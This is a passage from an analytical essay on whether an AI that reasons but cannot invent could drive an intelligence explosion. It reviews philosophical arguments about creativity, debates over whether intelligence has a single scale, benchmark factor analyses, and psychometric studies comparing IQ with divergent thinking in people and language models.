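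In *Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this the *intentional agency condition* and argue for dropping it. Intentional agency, as they define it, is acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. They hold that generative AI seems incapable of this, yet experts and ordinary people increasingly call its products creative. They found that the phrase "creative AI" became much more common in English-language books from about 2017. They admit that some of the writers may be denying that AI is creative, so the count is weak evidence of what people believe, and people could be wrong to call AI creative.

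Their alternative handles the spilled paint better. They suggest that when people call someone creative, they are inferring an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, including in situations that haven't come up. The clumsy visitor lacks this ability, and would probably just make more messes by knocking over more paints. Intentions are good evidence of the ability in people, but there can be other evidence. The Lovelace Test excludes hardware flukes for much the same reason.

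Whether agency affects what a system can do depends on which part of agency someone means. If a conscious engineer and an unconscious machine drew the same new engine, engines built from either drawing would burn the same amount of fuel. Perhaps only the engineer would deserve praise, but this would make no difference to an intelligence explosion.

A machine may need goals to invent things, and it may need to choose some of them itself. Simon worked on one puzzle from Milwaukee for 52 years, which a system that never kept to a goal couldn't do. But the intentional agency condition also requires consciousness. Pearson and colleagues use the word "agent" for any goal-directed system, conscious or not, and AlphaGo pursued wins without, as far as anyone can tell, wanting them. Someone who thinks consciousness affects capability has to say what an unconscious system with the same goals couldn't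 do.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Moruzzi asks how creativity and general intelligence depend on each other. Her evidence includes a 2019 survey at the University of Nottingham, in which 203 people answered questions about art and AI. Just over half thought AI could be creative, but 90% would rather buy a painting by a person. About two-thirds of the respondents had an academic background, and she treats the results as a starting point for discussion.

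Many respondents said that AI lacked flexibility, broad experience and the ability to judge its own work. Researchers also consider these necessary for general intelligence, so Moruzzi concludes that creativity is a crucial part of it. Because respondents also mentioned feelings, personality and charisma, she suggests that general intelligence might not be enough for creativity.

Taken literally, these conclusions conflict. If general intelligence requires creativity, then anything with general intelligence is creative, so general intelligence is enough for creativity. The conclusions are compatible only if they use "creative" in different senses. General intelligence could require the ability to create, while people might refuse to *call* a generally intelligent machine creative because it has no feelings. Moruzzi's wording supports this reading, since her tentative hypothesis is about what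 people would accept.

Creativity, at least in the sense of producing new and valuable things, is not sufficient for general intelligence. A program whose chip design was patented in the 1980s could do little else.

The remaining claim is that the ability to create is necessary for general intelligence. The survey can't establish this, because it records what people think AI lacks. The plague example, in which even a perfect reasoner is stuck until someone has a new idea, offers better support. But it shows only that some problems require new concepts, and a system could fail at those problems and still meet a definition of general intelligence that requires competence on *most* tasks.

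### If the arguments succeeded

If Lovelace was right about all computers, every computer is at best a pure analyst. Nobody could build Good's ultraintelligent machine, and people would have to supply each new kind of design.

If Deutsch's argument is right, a pure analyst can't become an inventor by running faster or reading more data, though somebody might write a different program that could invent. If Larson's is also right, no known method leads to such a program, so an intelligence explosion would require a discovery about abduction that may never come.

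The abstraction barrier would limit a purely analytical machine to what follows from existing human concepts. That may be an enormous amount, and working through it could transform medicine and engineering, but the machine would not find the next concept on the scale of gravity or infection.

Under the argument from agency, unconscious machines would be called "uncreative" even if they invent things, so the label would show nothing about what the pure analyst can do. If superintelligence requires creativity in that sense, an unconscious machine could design its own successors and set off an intelligence explosion without counting as superintelligent.

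## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Some writers object to the word "superintelligent" for the more general reason that, in their view, minds can't be ranked on one scale. If a machine is far above people in some ways and far below them in others, they think the question "Is it more intelligent than humans?" has no overall answer. On this view, people should ask about particular abilities, such as checking proofs or inventing engines, rather than whether the pure analyst is a superintelligence.

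### No ladder of minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, suggests trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale. He says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its mind is weak in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

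The animals don't quite prove that intelligence has no single scale. Kelly admits that they might have some general intelligence that nobody knows how to measure. Even if nobody can rank all eight, some comparisons between minds may still be easy.

Kelly also argues from engineering that nobody can optimise a machine in every respect at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

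This prediction fits badly with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because it describes what a smarter machine would have to do. The prediction also doesn't follow from the trade-offs. A general machine might do worse than a specialised machine at each task and still do better than people at all of them. People face trade-offs too, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, while a machine can use far more power and use a calculator for arithmetic.

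### Savant systems

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) keeps the idea of superintelligence but adds a broader category. She calls an AI *hyperintelligent* if it is either a superintelligence, which outsmarts people in every way, or a *savant system*, which combines extreme abilities with significant deficits. She counts chatbots as savant systems. They can write ten pages in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes.

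Her savants need not be narrow. She considers chatbots general intelligences because they bring together material from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses do. But they aren't *strict AGI*, her term for AI that behaves just like a normal person on cognitive tasks. She doubts AI will ever pass through that stage, since engineers would have to slow a chatbot down to make it write like a person and have no reason to. A savant could therefore become a superintelligence by losing its deficits, without ever resembling a human.

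The pure analyst is a savant system in this sense, so it is hyperintelligent but not superintelligent. This description is sensible, but it puts the analyst in the same category as a chatbot that reasons far less well.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on Schneider's work but want to drop the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

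1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general if it covers a wider range of goals and environments.
2. A system can be good at achieving one kind of goal and bad at another, and there are a huge number of possible goals and environments.
3. Nobody can list and weigh them all without making arbitrary choices.
4. So intelligence has no single scale.

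They imagine a Model X that combines a system's results into an intelligence score of 3.56. They write that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. The example with ten abilities had this problem, because the pure analyst's average score was far above a human expert's, but its minimum score was below the expert's.

The Legg–Hutter measure starts from a similar definition of intelligence and produces one number, but that number depends on the choice of programming language. The measure gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can simulate, and the length of that program varies between languages. If the program for an environment is 10 bits shorter in one language than in another, the environment gets 1,024 times the weight. Choosing a language therefore means choosing weights, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel say nobody can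 avoid.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion is still stronger than their argument supports. Health has no single scale either, since there is no correct way to weigh a bad knee against poor hearing. Yet an Olympic rower is healthier than someone in intensive care on every reasonable weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept comparisons like this when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The lack of a scale is a problem only when reasonable weightings give different answers, as they do for the pure analyst.

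Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind *familiar* to the degree that it thinks like "us" and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. A mind that acts as people do but works by different means is outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman insight and surprising mistakes even within one subject.

An experiment in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) offers some support for this view. Eleven people and ten AI models searched for tokens hidden in boxes, trying not to reopen boxes they had already found empty. People mostly went wrong by forgetting which boxes they had opened, and they scored almost perfectly once they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. Only GPT-5 and Gemini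 3 Pro tended to do worse on the same versions of the tasks as people did. Haznitrama and colleagues describe these as the top two models, so AI's strengths and weaknesses may become more like people's as it improves, though ten models are too few to establish a trend.

If AI is strange, testers should be careful about what they infer from a single result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a program mislabel them. Critics have cited these mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that people lack general intelligence. They are equally wary of successes, because a high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a person but doesn't show that a machine has them.

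On this view, if a system had only analytical capability, nobody could infer from its brilliant proofs that it can invent, or from its failure to invent that its proofs are wrong.

### How much a savant can do

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that savants may be a more urgent danger than superintelligences. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, defines a savant as a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. In his diagrams, a savant is above human level in two of 20 domains, and a superintelligence in 17.

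Sotos points out that a savant and a person working together are at least as good as a person alone in all 20 domains and much better in two. He argues that such a pair could do most of the harm people fear from a superintelligence, and sooner. For example, a superintelligence might design a microbe to cause a plague, but malicious people with specialised biology software could attempt this without waiting for one.

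He supports the argument with a calculation. If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing civilisation to collapse, it has an even chance of lasting 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist shortens this by only 28 days.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the 231 years to about 13. He argues that 50,000 people are likely to acquire this ability before anyone builds such a machine. So he has a reasonable case that savants could be dangerous first, but a weaker one that a superintelligence would add little risk.

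The pure analyst is superhuman in far more than two domains, so it would presumably make a more powerful partner than the savant in Sotos's diagram. Its human partner would still have to supply the new concepts, and would do so at human speed.

### The common factor across AI benchmarks

The main reply to this view is that abilities tend to be correlated. If a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, different weightings will rank most models in much the same order, so it matters little that the weights are arbitrary. Psychologists have long extracted a common factor from human test scores, and researchers have now done the same with AI models' scores.

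Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. They found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance, which roughly means three-quarters of the differences between models. Each test has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the variance on that test that the factor explains. The highest loading was 0.943, for a set of graduate-level science questions, and the lowest was 0.768, for a collection of very hard academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam:

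0.943² = 0.89 and 0.768² = 0.59

The factor explains 89% of the variance on the science questions and 59% on the exam. The average over all ten tests is 75%.

Other studies also find that scores are correlated, but they disagree on the number of factors. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed published scores for 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors, comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. These three factors aren't independent, so the two findings disagree less than they appear to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension had a correlation of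 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning.

Part of the common factor arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026) measured this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using 19 models and five benchmarks. One factor explained 90% of the variance before he subtracted the general improvement over time, and 77% afterward. That is still a strong factor, though the sample is small.

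Krakauer also looked for the kind of trade-offs Kelly expects. After he subtracted the common factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, and he concluded that models improve at some tasks at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five tests had nearly equal loadings on that factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a positive score on one test requires a negative score on another. If the remaining scores vary equally on all five tests, the average correlation has to be −0.25. Krakauer reports an average of −0.24, which is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.

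### What the factor leaves out

Even a very strong common factor wouldn't show that AI systems have balanced abilities, because it measures how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. Suppose three models are 10, 20 and 30 times as good as a human expert at calculation, but only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 times as good at invention. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, even though all three are savants.

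The factor also can't rank a system that breaks the pattern. Taller people tend to be heavier, so it is usually clear which of two people is bigger. But that correlation doesn't settle whether a tall, thin person is bigger than a short, heavy one.

A common factor could still be evidence that nobody is likely to build a pure analyst by accident. If models that reason better also invent better, engineers who improve one ability will probably improve the other to some extent. But showing that they do requires tests of invention, and the studies that found a single factor mostly used other kinds of test.

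The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed cover science and mathematics questions, programming, long documents, following instructions and using software tools, and none tests creativity. Ilić and Gignac chose tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. One of them, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a described situation, which is analysis even on the narrow reading. The five tests behind Krakauer's 90% figure cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics.

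Some of these tests may require a little creativity. A competition problem can require a trick the model has never seen, and a program can be new even if its purpose isn't. But the tests measure whether the answers are correct and the code works, not how the model arrived at them. A model that solved McCarthy's chessboard puzzle by brute search would get the same mark as one that found the proof using the colours of the squares.

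Scores on a new kind of test can also correlate only weakly with scores on older ones. Haznitrama and colleagues gave their ten models visual puzzles that involve working out the missing picture in a pattern. The correlation between these scores and the models' average on standard benchmarks was only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that the abilities are separate. The full set of tests, which also included the hidden tokens and a card-sorting task, had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

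Creative tests might behave like the puzzles or like the full set. The common factor can't show which, because one would expect a strong factor among analytical tests whether or not creativity correlates with analytical ability.

### Comparisons that need no scale

Even if intelligence has no single scale, some comparisons make sense. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Establishing this doesn't require weighting one ability against another. A pure analyst that makes fewer mistakes than an older one, and is no worse in any other way, dominates it. But neither the pure analyst nor a person who can invent dominates the other, because each is better at something.

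Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine still works for the same reason. Because it covers *all* intellectual activities, such a machine would surpass people however anyone weighted those activities. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" is easier to dispute, because someone has to decide which exceptions are acceptable. The superintelligence in Sotos's diagram has three exceptions out of 20. Most people would accept a superintelligence that was bad at wine tasting, but perhaps not one that couldn't form a new concept.

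Minds with different strengths can be ranked only by deciding how much each ability counts, but that decision need not be arbitrary if people have a purpose in mind. For example, a journal looking for mistakes in proofs should prefer the pure analyst to any mathematician, while a university trying to found a new field should prefer the mathematician.

One can also describe an intelligence explosion without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is some quantity of intelligence to plot. Kelly expects a spread of new kinds of mind, less like a nuclear explosion than like the Cambrian explosion, when many groups of animals appeared. But Good's argument requires only machines that keep getting better at designing machines. Engineers could measure that improvement by how well each new design performs, without deciding how intelligent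 its designer was.

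## Whether analysis and creativity come apart in people

Psychologists have studied creativity in people for about seventy years and have often compared it with intelligence. To see what their evidence could show, imagine a chart with one dot for each person. A dot goes further to the right if the person has more analytical ability, and higher up if they have more creative ability. People often run together three claims about such a chart:

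- The two abilities are *correlated*, so the dots tend to rise from left to right.
- Analytical ability is *necessary* for creative ability, so the top left corner is empty.
- Analytical ability is *sufficient* for creative ability, so the bottom right corner is empty.

The pure analyst would be a dot on the bottom edge, further right than any person. If analytical ability were sufficient for creative ability in every kind of mind, nobody could build such a machine. Psychologists have argued much more about whether intelligence is necessary for creativity. That question matters less here because the pure analyst would be highly intelligent.

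### One ability or several

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, even ones as different as French and music. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*, which later psychologists found in almost every large set of mental tests. It usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores. The common factor across AI benchmarks accounts for a larger share. An IQ score is mostly an estimate of *g*, on a scale where the average is 100 and about 2% of people score above 130.

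Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, describe a widely used model that places *g* above several broad abilities. These include *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, and *crystallised intelligence*, the knowledge and skills people gain from school and experience. Tests of both consist mostly of questions with a correct answer, so they come much closer to measuring analysis than invention.

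The American psychologist J. P. Guilford thought that intelligence tests left out part of thinking. He distinguished *convergent thinking*, which works towards a single right answer, from *divergent thinking*, which produces many different answers to an open question. In the most popular test of divergent thinking, people list unusual uses for a common object such as a newspaper. Psychologists may count the ideas (*fluency*), count the different kinds of idea (*flexibility*), or judge how unusual and clever the ideas are (*originality*). Fluency is a poor measure of creative ability because a dull idea counts as much as a clever one.

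Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. In *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* (Sternberg, 2018), he writes that people need creative thinking to come up with ideas, analytical thinking to decide whether those ideas are good, and practical thinking to carry them out and persuade others of their value.

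Sternberg's evidence that the abilities are distinct includes tests of *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people pick up on the job without being taught. One question describes a subordinate who asks a manager how to succeed in business. Test-takers rate several pieces of advice, and examiners compare their ratings with those of experts. Sternberg reports that the scores correlate weakly with conventional intelligence tests and help predict job performance even after controlling for *g*.

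Critics argue that Sternberg's measures largely overlap with *g*. In 2003 the psychologist Nathan Brody reanalysed results from Sternberg's test of the three abilities and argued that its parts correlate too strongly with one another, and with ordinary intelligence tests, to count as measures of separate abilities. Linda Gottfredson argued in the same year that the evidence for a distinct practical intelligence was much weaker than Sternberg claimed.

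Sternberg replied that *g* looks general only because conventional tests cover a narrow range of tasks. He also thinks the format of a test can create some of the overlap between scores. In a study of about a thousand students that he and his colleagues published in 2006, the multiple-choice tests clustered together whichever ability they were supposed to measure. Open-ended creative tasks, such as writing a story to fit an odd title, formed a separate cluster.

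The story-writing results are better evidence for a separate creative ability than the tacit-knowledge tests are. The tacit-knowledge tests involve rating someone else's advice, which is analysis even on the narrow reading, so a pure analyst that knew enough about office work could do well on them.

### How strongly the abilities correlate

In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined earlier studies of intelligence and divergent thinking. There were 21 studies covering 45,880 people, according to RIOT IQ (2026), which sells intelligence tests. Kim found an average correlation of 0.174 between the two, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

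With a correlation of 0.174, intelligence and divergent thinking scores share about 3% of their variance. A correlation of 0.2 would raise this to 4%. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 56 out of 100 people with above-average intelligence would also be above average in divergent thinking, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

These figures are too low, because neither test is perfectly reliable. Someone who takes two versions of the same test on different days will get slightly different scores, depending on luck, tiredness and which questions come up. Such random errors hide part of any real relationship. Psychologists correct for them with this formula:

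corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

A reliability of 1 means that a test has no random error, and 0 means that its scores are nothing else. Gerwig and colleagues assumed reliabilities of 0.78 for divergent-thinking tests and 0.79 for intelligence tests where studies hadn't reported them. With those values, Kim's correlation becomes

0.174 / √(0.78 × 0.79) = 0.22

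and the shared variance rises from 3% to 5%.

Gerwig and colleagues combined 849 correlations from 112 studies covering 34,610 people. After correcting for unreliability, they found an average correlation of 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. Studies published after Kim's review did not give significantly different results from earlier ones, so Gerwig and colleagues attributed the increase over Kim's average to the correction.

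The correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking varies around this average, depending on how the test is given and scored. When researchers presented the test as a game with no time limit, the correlation was too small to distinguish from zero. It was about 0.20 for fluency, and 0.31 to 0.37 when people took a formal test, knew that they should be creative, and were scored for originality. This fits the view that creating is partly judging, because someone trying to be original has to reject obvious ideas, which isn't necessary when the goal is only a long list.

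Studies that combine several tests of each ability tend to find stronger links. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, cite recent correlations between 0.40 and 0.51. A brain-imaging study, *Intelligence and Creativity Share a Common Cognitive and Neural Basis* (2020), found a correlation of 0.63 after using a statistical model to remove measurement error, so the two abilities shared about 40% of their variance. In the same study, the network of brain connections that predicted people's general intelligence scores shared 46% of its connections with the network that predicted their creative ability scores. Many of the shared connections were in regions that help control attention.

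Even with better statistics, it isn't clear whether intelligence tests and divergent thinking tests measure different things. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, gave people both kinds of test and compared the results with nine models chosen in advance. None of the models fitted well, so the study didn't settle the question.

Intelligence test scores also correlate only weakly with real creative work. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average of 0.16. The correlation was stronger for achievement in science than in the arts, perhaps because scientific work relies more on the reasoning that intelligence tests measure.

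Analytical and creative ability are correlated, but the size of the correlation depends heavily on how researchers measure both. People who are strong in one and weak in the other would be more common if the correlation were 0.2 than if it were 0.6.

### Whether intelligence is necessary

Guilford wrote that a high IQ is "almost a necessary condition" for strong divergent thinking but not a sufficient one. On his view, the dots on a chart of divergent thinking against IQ should form a rough triangle. People with low IQs would all score low on divergent thinking, while people with high IQs could score anywhere from low to high.

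Other psychologists turned this into the *threshold hypothesis*, according to which more intelligent people tend to be more creative up to a certain IQ, usually set at 120, and extra intelligence beyond that makes little or no difference.

Weiss and colleagues point out that a triangular plot of creativity against intelligence does not imply a threshold, because the triangle can get steadily taller towards the right without any point at which intelligence stops mattering. Guilford and a colleague plotted scores from 25 verbal tests of divergent thinking and got a triangle for 20 of them, but they found no break in the relationship and concluded that there was no threshold.

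Researchers used to test the hypothesis by splitting people into two groups at an IQ of 120 and comparing the correlation between IQ and creativity in each. Kim found correlations of 0.235 below 120 and 0.201 above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The method is also biased towards the hypothesis. The upper group covers a narrower range of IQs, and intelligence tests contain few questions hard enough to separate its members, so its correlation tends to be lower even if the relationship between IQ and creativity doesn't change at 120.

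Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, estimated the threshold from the data. They tested 297 people and used *segmented regression*, in which a computer tries many dividing points, fits one straight line to the people below each point and another to those above it, and keeps the point where the two lines fit best. For the number of ideas, the line bent at an IQ of about 85. It bent at about 100 for producing two original ideas and at about 120 for producing many. They found no bend for creative achievement in real life.

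The paper took this as support for the threshold hypothesis, but the thresholds may rise only because harder tests have higher ceilings. If most people with an IQ of 100 can think of two original ideas, a test that requires only two can't show whether a higher IQ helps. On a harder test, scores keep rising with IQ for longer before they level off. Real achievement has hardly any ceiling, which would explain why no threshold appeared there.

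Later studies disagree about whether the bend exists and where it is. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, found bends below 120 among Chinese children aged 11 to 13. Weiss and colleagues found none in two samples, using three methods, and recommended that psychologists abandon the hypothesis. Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?*, also found none among 854 children. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, found a bend at 102 in the number of uses that students in Hong Kong could think of for common objects.

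| Study | People | Measure of creativity | IQ at which the line bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jauk and colleagues | 297 | Number of ideas | 85 |
| | | Two original ideas | 100 |
| | | Many original ideas | 120 |
| | | Creative achievement | No bend |
| Shi and colleagues | 568 | Number and variety of ideas | 109 |
| | | Originality | 117 |
| Weiss and colleagues | 456 and 438 | Several tests | No bend |
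| Dechaume and colleagues | 854 | Several tests | No bend |
| Chiang and colleagues | 9,358 | Number of ideas | 102 |

The Hong Kong study is by far the largest, but the bend it found at an IQ of 102 is weak evidence of a general threshold. Ten extra IQ points went with about one extra idea below that score and about 0.3 of an idea above it. A model with the bend fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line. The bend also moved with age, from about 110 in children under ten to about 95 in the oldest students. The students weren't typical, since they came from an enrichment programme and had an average IQ of nearly 120.

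Yet the figure of 120 still appears in reference works. Moglia and Abalos-Merino (2024) write in *Creativity and intelligence* that unusually creative people rarely have IQs below 120. The newer studies give little reason to single out that number.

Intelligence can be necessary for creativity even if there is no threshold, and Dechaume and colleagues tested necessity separately. In their sample, 238 of the 854 children had IQs above 130. The creativity test had two kinds of tasks. In *divergent-exploratory* tasks, children produce many ideas from one starting point. In *convergent-integrative* tasks, they combine several elements into a single original work, such as a drawing or a story. Despite its name, convergent-integrative thinking is creative and has little to do with finding a single right answer.

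The researchers used *necessary condition analysis*, which involves checking whether the top left corner of the chart is empty. They found that high scores on the integrative tasks required a minimum level of overall IQ or fluid reasoning, while high scores on the exploratory tasks required a minimum speed at simple mental work. So intelligence, or some part of it, appeared necessary, but which part depended on the kind of creative thinking.

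Weiss and colleagues warn that the method doesn't account for sampling error and is very sensitive to unusual cases. One child with low reasoning scores and a brilliant story could put a point in the empty corner. The corner can also be empty by chance, since few children are extreme on both measures. The data therefore support the weaker claim that very low intelligence makes some kinds of creative work unlikely, but they don't establish a precise minimum.

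### Whether intelligence is sufficient

Intelligence is probably not sufficient for creativity, because the correlations between them make it unlikely that all highly intelligent people are highly creative. If IQ and divergent thinking both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.25, about 30% of people with an IQ of 130 would be below average in divergent thinking. Even at 0.63, the figure from the brain-imaging study, about 5% would be.

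Evidence about much higher ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the project identified most of its participants at about age 12 with the SAT, a test for much older students applying to university. An ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate them, which matters because the top 1% runs from an IQ of about 137 to above 200, more than a third of the whole range.

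Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow used the project's data in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*. They followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and recorded who obtained a patent or published scientific work. They compared people with the same level of degree, since higher scorers might otherwise have published more just because more of them had doctorates. People with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or publication, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate.

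This is good evidence against a threshold for scientific achievement. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) likewise concludes that differences in ability still matter within the top 1%. In figures from the same project, 13.2% of people in the top quarter of this group held patents, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter, though most people even in the top quarter held none.

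The pattern is similar among people with even higher scores. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports on 259 people whom Duke University had identified in adolescence as having IQs of at least 160. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents. In a comparable group of 320 from the mathematics project, 15% held patents by age 38, according to figures quoted by Thompson (2016).

Patents miss a great deal of creative work, however, such as novels, so a lack of patents is hardly evidence that an intelligent person isn't creative. Vanderbilt University (2014) credits the same 320 people with 128 creative written works and more than 1,000 achievements in the fine arts. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, followed 2,409 people and found that the difference between their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 helped to predict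 whether their creative work would be literary or scientific.

Someone can also have the ability to invent and never use it. A brilliant tax lawyer, for example, may never have invented anything because they preferred tax law. Sternberg thinks most people who fail to be creative are able to be, but are afraid of defying other people's opinions. If he is right, low creative achievement among clever people partly reflects caution.

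So high intelligence isn't enough for high scores on creativity tests or for creative achievement. It could still be enough for some creative ability, which a pure analyst by definition lacks.

### What the human data can't show

Many people are strong at analysis and weak at creativity, but everyone whom psychologists test can produce some new ideas. On average, the students in Hong Kong listed between eleven and twelve uses for an object. So the studies show that one ability can be much stronger than the other, but they don't show whether a mind could reason superbly with no creative ability at all.

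A low correlation also doesn't show that the abilities are independent. Nobody can run without a heart, but having a heart doesn't correlate with running speed, because every runner has one. Similarly, creating and analysing could both depend on an ability that every healthy person has, and comparing people wouldn't reveal it.

The tests are also weak proxies for invention. A psychologist chooses the newspaper and asks for uses, so the people tested don't have to find a problem or make anything work, and they usually finish in a few minutes. Moglia and Abalos-Merino report that divergent-thinking scores stop predicting creative productivity well among highly creative people, who are most relevant to an intelligence explosion. A change as large as Kekulé's in chemistry is so rare that even a study of 9,358 students would probably include nobody who will ever make one.

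Intelligence tests aren't pure tests of analysis. In Raven's Matrices, which Chiang and colleagues used, people see a pattern with a piece missing and choose the piece from a list, but they have to work out the rule behind the pattern themselves. If thinking of the rule takes a little creativity, intelligence tests and creativity tests partly measure the same thing, and the correlation between them is weaker evidence about whether analysis can exist without creativity.

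Overlapping brain networks may help explain why analytical and creative abilities go together in people, but engineers can build machines differently, so the two need not go together in machines. People who are better at arithmetic tend to have larger vocabularies, yet a pocket calculator can do arithmetic and has no vocabulary. Language models are trained on human writing, so they may resemble people more closely than a calculator does, but researchers can find out only by testing them.

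## Whether analysis and creativity come apart in AI systems

Analytical ability without creative ability may be easier to find in AI systems than in people, because some of these systems now far outdo most people at set problems. Researchers have tested the creativity of such systems in two ways. Some give language models the tests that psychologists give to people, or ask them for metaphors and research proposals. Others give AI systems questions that nobody has answered and see whether they can answer them.

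### Lists of unrelated words

Many comparisons use the Divergent Association Task, in which a person or a model lists ten words that are as different as possible. A computer scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words, estimated from how people use them in ordinary text.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025, using 500 lists from each model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored higher than the average person. When the researchers turned up the setting that makes its output more random, its average score was higher than 72% of the human scores. But the top half of the people had a higher average score than any model.

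The comparison with the top half of people is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it sounds, because it sets the best human lists against all of a model's lists. Even if a model's scores were distributed exactly like people's, the top half of people would still beat the model's average. GPT-4's repetition was a clearer weakness. It used the word "microscope" in 70% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

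In Boden's terms, the task tests at most part of combinational creativity, since it doesn't require joining the words into an idea. A worse problem is that no family of models tested in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) scored higher than lists of nouns drawn at random from a large database of English words. A random list has no value, so it isn't creative on the standard definition. The task may still work for people, whose scores correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, because people don't usually choose words at random.

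Nakajima and colleagues then asked for words that differed from one another but were all related to a given word, such as "unity". Smaller models often did best. More advanced models chose words that fitted the given word better but varied less, perhaps because their makers had trained them to give appropriate answers.

*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) compared 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 26,585 people. Larger models tended to list more varied words, but the gains shrank as size increased. The same happened when the models wrote plot summaries for films. The researchers relied on estimates of the commercial models' sizes, but the pattern remained when they left out the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

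These results bear on whether engineers might accidentally build a system that can analyze but not create. That is unlikely if models that reason better are also more inventive. On word lists, that link looks weak among the most advanced models. But picking words at random can produce a winning score on such a test, so the test is poor evidence either way, and other tests give different answers. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found GPT-4 more original than people on three tests. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the findings in this area as contradictory, probably because the studies used different methods.

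### Metaphors about time

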